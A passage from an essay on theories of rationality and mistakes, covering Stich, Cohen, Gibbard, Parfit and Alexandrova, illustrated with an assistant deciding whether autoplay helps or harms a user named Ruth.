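Dennett went further than Lewis in one respect. *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich, 1985) attributes to him the argument that only a fully rational creature can have beliefs and desires. If so, no experiment could show that people reason irrationally, because a creature that was less than fully rational would have no beliefs to reason from.

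Stich replies with the selection task, a puzzle by the psychologists Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird. Suppose four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side? The answer is E and 7. The 7 matters because a vowel behind it would break the rule, while the rule allows any letter behind the 4. Only five of 128 university students solved an equivalent puzzle with circles. The most common answers were the equivalents of E and 4, or E alone.

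Some people then uncovered the equivalent of the 7, agreed that it broke the rule, and still insisted that they hadn't needed to see it. They understood the question and clearly believed something false. Stich suggests that we can attribute beliefs to people as long as they resemble us, errors included, and we can easily imagine making this error ourselves. If he is right, attributing wants to people requires us to assume that their errors are familiar ones, not that they are fully rational. Experiments can show which errors are common.

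The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen reached the same conclusion as Dennett by a different argument. His paper *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* appeared in Behavioral and Brain Sciences in 1981 with 29 commentaries, including ones by Kahneman, Tversky, Wason and Stich. Cohen argues that we justify rules of reasoning by comparing them with our intuitions about particular cases and keeping the simplest set of rules that fits most of those intuitions. A psychologist describing people's underlying ability to reason would use the same intuitions in the same way, and so would arrive at the same rules. He concludes that this ability must be correct by the standard we use to judge it.

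Cohen accepts that people make mistakes, but he compares these mistakes to slips of the tongue, which don't show that a speaker has the wrong grammar. Someone who fails the selection task may be tired or distracted, or may have misunderstood the question. Some evidence fits this. When the rule was that a sealed envelope must have a fivepenny stamp, 22 out of 24 people checked the right envelopes.

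Stich objects that people may not all have the same underlying ability. French and Korean speakers have different grammars, and nobody asks which grammar is correct. If people also have different rules of reasoning, Cohen has to say which rules are right. He could say that everyone's rules are right for them, but then a stupid inference would be fine as long as it came naturally. He could side with the majority, but majorities can be wrong about statistics. For example, people who do exceptionally well on one test usually do less well on the next, because part of their first score was luck. Most people probably ignore this and predict badly as a result.

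Stich thinks that in practice we defer to experts about what counts as a mistake. Many educated people find it hard to believe that, because of luck, extreme scores tend to be followed by scores closer to the average, but they learn to distrust their intuitions about it. Deferring to experts works for the selection task, because logicians agree about the answer. It is less useful for Allais's gambles, because the experts, Allais and Savage, disagreed.

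Stich also discusses the argument that evolution must have made people rational, since false beliefs are dangerous. In experiments by John Garcia, rats ate food with a distinctive taste, and the researchers then made them ill with radiation. The rats avoided that taste from then on. If most illness in wild rats comes from something other than food, this habit leads them to the wrong conclusion most of the time. But it could help them survive, because avoiding a safe food does a rat little harm, while eating poison can kill it.

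A similar idea is to count a bias as rational if it would have served people's ancestors well. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly false. Staying awake whenever something interesting was happening might have helped Ruth's ancestors have more children, but that would be little evidence of whether it is good for Ruth.

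### Expressing a norm

The philosopher Allan Gibbard gave another account in his 1990 book *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings*. He proposed that calling a choice rational or irrational expresses one's acceptance of norms that permit it or rule it out. On this view, when Ruth's friend calls the fourth episode a mistake, he is taking a stand on what to do in her position, not describing a property of the episode.

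This is different from reporting his own attitudes. If "that was a mistake" meant "I accept norms that rule it out", Ruth could answer "Yes, I know you do" and still maintain that she had made no mistake, so they wouldn't be disagreeing. A psychologist could also prove him right by confirming that he accepts those norms, which would be absurd. Similarly, someone who says that it is raining expresses a belief, but she is talking about the weather, and we check this by looking out of the window.

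Expressivism, as philosophers call this kind of view, explains the dispute between Savage and Allais well. They agreed about every prize and ticket but disagreed about whether choosing A and D was an error, because they accepted different norms. Expressivism also explains why such judgments tend to affect what people do. Savage, for example, changed his choice when he concluded that he had made an error.

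The standard objection to expressivism, from the philosopher Peter Geach, concerns sentences like "If the fourth episode was a mistake, the assistant should have turned autoplay off." Someone can say this without accepting any norm against the fourth episode. But if she later decides that it was a mistake, she can validly conclude that the assistant should have turned autoplay off. Expressivists have to explain how "mistake" can mean the same thing in the conditional and in her later judgment.

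Gibbard's answer uses pairs, each combining a complete description of the facts with a complete set of norms. "The fourth episode was a mistake" excludes every pair whose norms permit the episode, given the facts. The "if" sentence excludes every pair whose norms forbid the episode but permit the assistant to leave autoplay on. The only pairs that remain are those whose norms require the assistant to turn autoplay off, so the conclusion follows. Critics reply that this describes which combinations conflict but doesn't explain why accepting conflicting norms is inconsistent in the way that believing a contradiction is.

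If Gibbard is right, a researcher who calls a pattern of choices irrational is making a judgment that no data could confirm or refute. Facts can still be relevant, because most norms refer to them. If the friend's norm is to avoid choices one will regret, he should withdraw his criticism when he learns that Ruth never regrets staying up.

### A true judgment that isn't about behaviour

Realists agree that calling a choice a mistake is a normative judgment, but they think such a judgment can be true regardless of which norms people accept. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains an example that supports them. A man cares about his future pain in the usual way, except that he doesn't care at all about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a mildly painful one next Wednesday. He knows how much it will hurt, and when Tuesday comes he will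 mind as much as anyone.

The man has no false beliefs about the operation, and his preference fits his attitude to Tuesdays. Most people would still say he is making a terrible mistake. A realist can say they are right, and that they would be right even if everyone came to share his attitude.

An expressivist will answer that people who say this are expressing a norm they would apply even to a world full of such men. Realism also faces an objection from J. L. Mackie, who argued in 1977 that facts that gave people reasons to act regardless of what they want would be unlike anything else in the universe, and that we would need a special faculty to detect them. Realists can reply that no instrument detects the correct answer to the selection task either. But logicians can prove that the card showing 7 needs to be turned over, and nobody has a comparable proof that an hour of sleep matters more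 than an hour of television.

If realism is true, a design team modelling Ruth could state its standard openly, get everyone to agree to it and still be wrong about which of her choices are mistakes. Her choice data would be no more informative on that question than if realism were false.

### Failing one's own standards

Many economists and psychologists would prefer to avoid this dispute. They can define a mistake as a choice that fails the chooser's own standards, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did when they asked people which rules they wanted to follow. Whether Ruth made a mistake on Tuesday then depends on things that we can check:

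1. At noon on Tuesday, Ruth endorsed the rule "bed by eleven".
2. She understood what it implied for that evening.
3. She went to bed at twenty to one.

This view is appealing because it doesn't depend on anyone else's ideals. If the friend says she made a mistake, he is telling her something about her own aims, and she can correct him if he has misunderstood them.

But to conclude that she made a mistake, we must also assume that the noon rule counts, and not whatever she would endorse at 11:45. Armstrong and Mindermann give more reasons not to rely on people's assessments of themselves. They cite research showing that people's judgments of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that people have blind spots about their own biases. Psychologists could measure both effects, but to correct for them they would also need to know what the person's real standard is. If two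 orders of the questions produce different answers, the difference doesn't show which order brings out that standard.

Some people's standards also seem wrong. Parfit's man meets his own standard when he chooses agony on Tuesday, and the people who insisted that they hadn't needed to see the 7 were also meeting theirs. We can still say that those people made a mistake, because they presumably also wanted the right answer. But Parfit's man may have no other aim that conflicts with his choice. Anyone who calls his choice a mistake is applying a standard he doesn't share. Refusing to call it a mistake is also a value judgment, because it assumes that nobody should hold him to a standard he doesn't accept.

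### Is hyperbolic discounting a bias?

Alexandrova's account of mixed claims, which are empirical but presuppose a value judgment, doesn't require a choice between expressivism and realism. She asks how scientists should handle value judgments, whether or not those judgments state facts.

The claim that hyperbolic discounting is a bias seems partly descriptive and partly evaluative. The descriptive part, which experiments can test, is that people's preferences reverse over time in roughly the way the hyperbolic formula predicts. The evaluative part is that people's preferences shouldn't reverse in this way.

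The evaluative part of the claim is usually a standard that counts discounting as biased if delaying two rewards equally can reverse a person's preference between them. It's easy to overlook that this standard leaves out how little someone cares about the future. Suppose two people can each have $10 now or $1,000 in a week. One discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so the $1,000 is worth 1,000 / 8 = $125 to her today, and she waits. The other discounts exponentially, halving the value for each day of delay, so the $1,000 is worth 1,000 / 128 = $7.81 to him, and he takes the $10. Only her discounting can produce reversals, so by the usual standard she has a bias and he doesn't. Many people would still say that he is the one making the mistake, because he cares so little about next week, and measuring reversals can't show whether they are right.

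"Hyperbolic discounting is a bias" doesn't strictly meet Alexandrova's definition, because it classifies a pattern rather than relating two variables. "People who sleep badly show more present bias" does relate two variables, but it has very little evaluative content. A researcher could replace "show more present bias" with "reverse their preferences more often" and run the same study.

The definition fits claims about mistakes much better. One such claim is "autoplay makes Ruth choose badly more often". Suppose she spends ten evenings with autoplay on and ten with it off. At noon she always wants an early night, and at 11:45 she always wants a fourth episode. As before, she watches when autoplay is on and goes to bed when it is off.

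| Standard for a bad choice | Bad choices with autoplay on | Bad choices with autoplay off |
|---|---|---|
| Departs from what she wanted at noon | 10 | 0 |
| Departs from what she wanted at 11:45 | 0 | 10 |

The viewing log is the same in both rows, but autoplay causes all her bad choices by one standard and prevents them by the other. Alexandrova describes the same thing in research on well-being. Psychologists who measure well-being by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives can never find that someone who complains constantly is doing well, and those who measure it by pleasant feelings can never find that a tortured artist is doing well.

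One remedy is to state the standard in the claim: "If a bad choice is one that departs from the noon plan, autoplay makes Ruth choose badly more often." Anyone can accept this, whatever they think of noon plans. Alexandrova objects that someone still has to choose which of these conditional claims to study. She also thinks leaving the choice to philosophers or voters would waste what scientists know. For instance, developmental psychologists came to see attachment as crucial to children's well-being because they knew what happened to orphans in institutions.

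Peters (2020) defends the conditional version in *Values in science*. Researchers could avoid relying on their own values by picking a standard because nobody has studied it yet, or by reporting how many people endorse each one. If psychologists know something important about what is good for children, philosophers and voters who do their job properly will take it into account. A reader who sees the condition stated is also less likely to mistake the researchers' standard for a finding.

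Peters is persuasive about how to report research. A journal could print both rows of the table as conditional claims, and both would be true. But the rows support opposite autoplay settings, and Ruth's assistant can use only one at a time.

In such cases, Alexandrova would consult the people affected. Between 2010 and 2012, for example, the UK's Office for National Statistics asked the public to comment on its proposed measures of national well-being. It dealt with much of the disagreement by including as many items as it practically could, from happiness to life expectancy. The assistant can't do this when the third episode ends at 11:45, because autoplay has to be either on or off.
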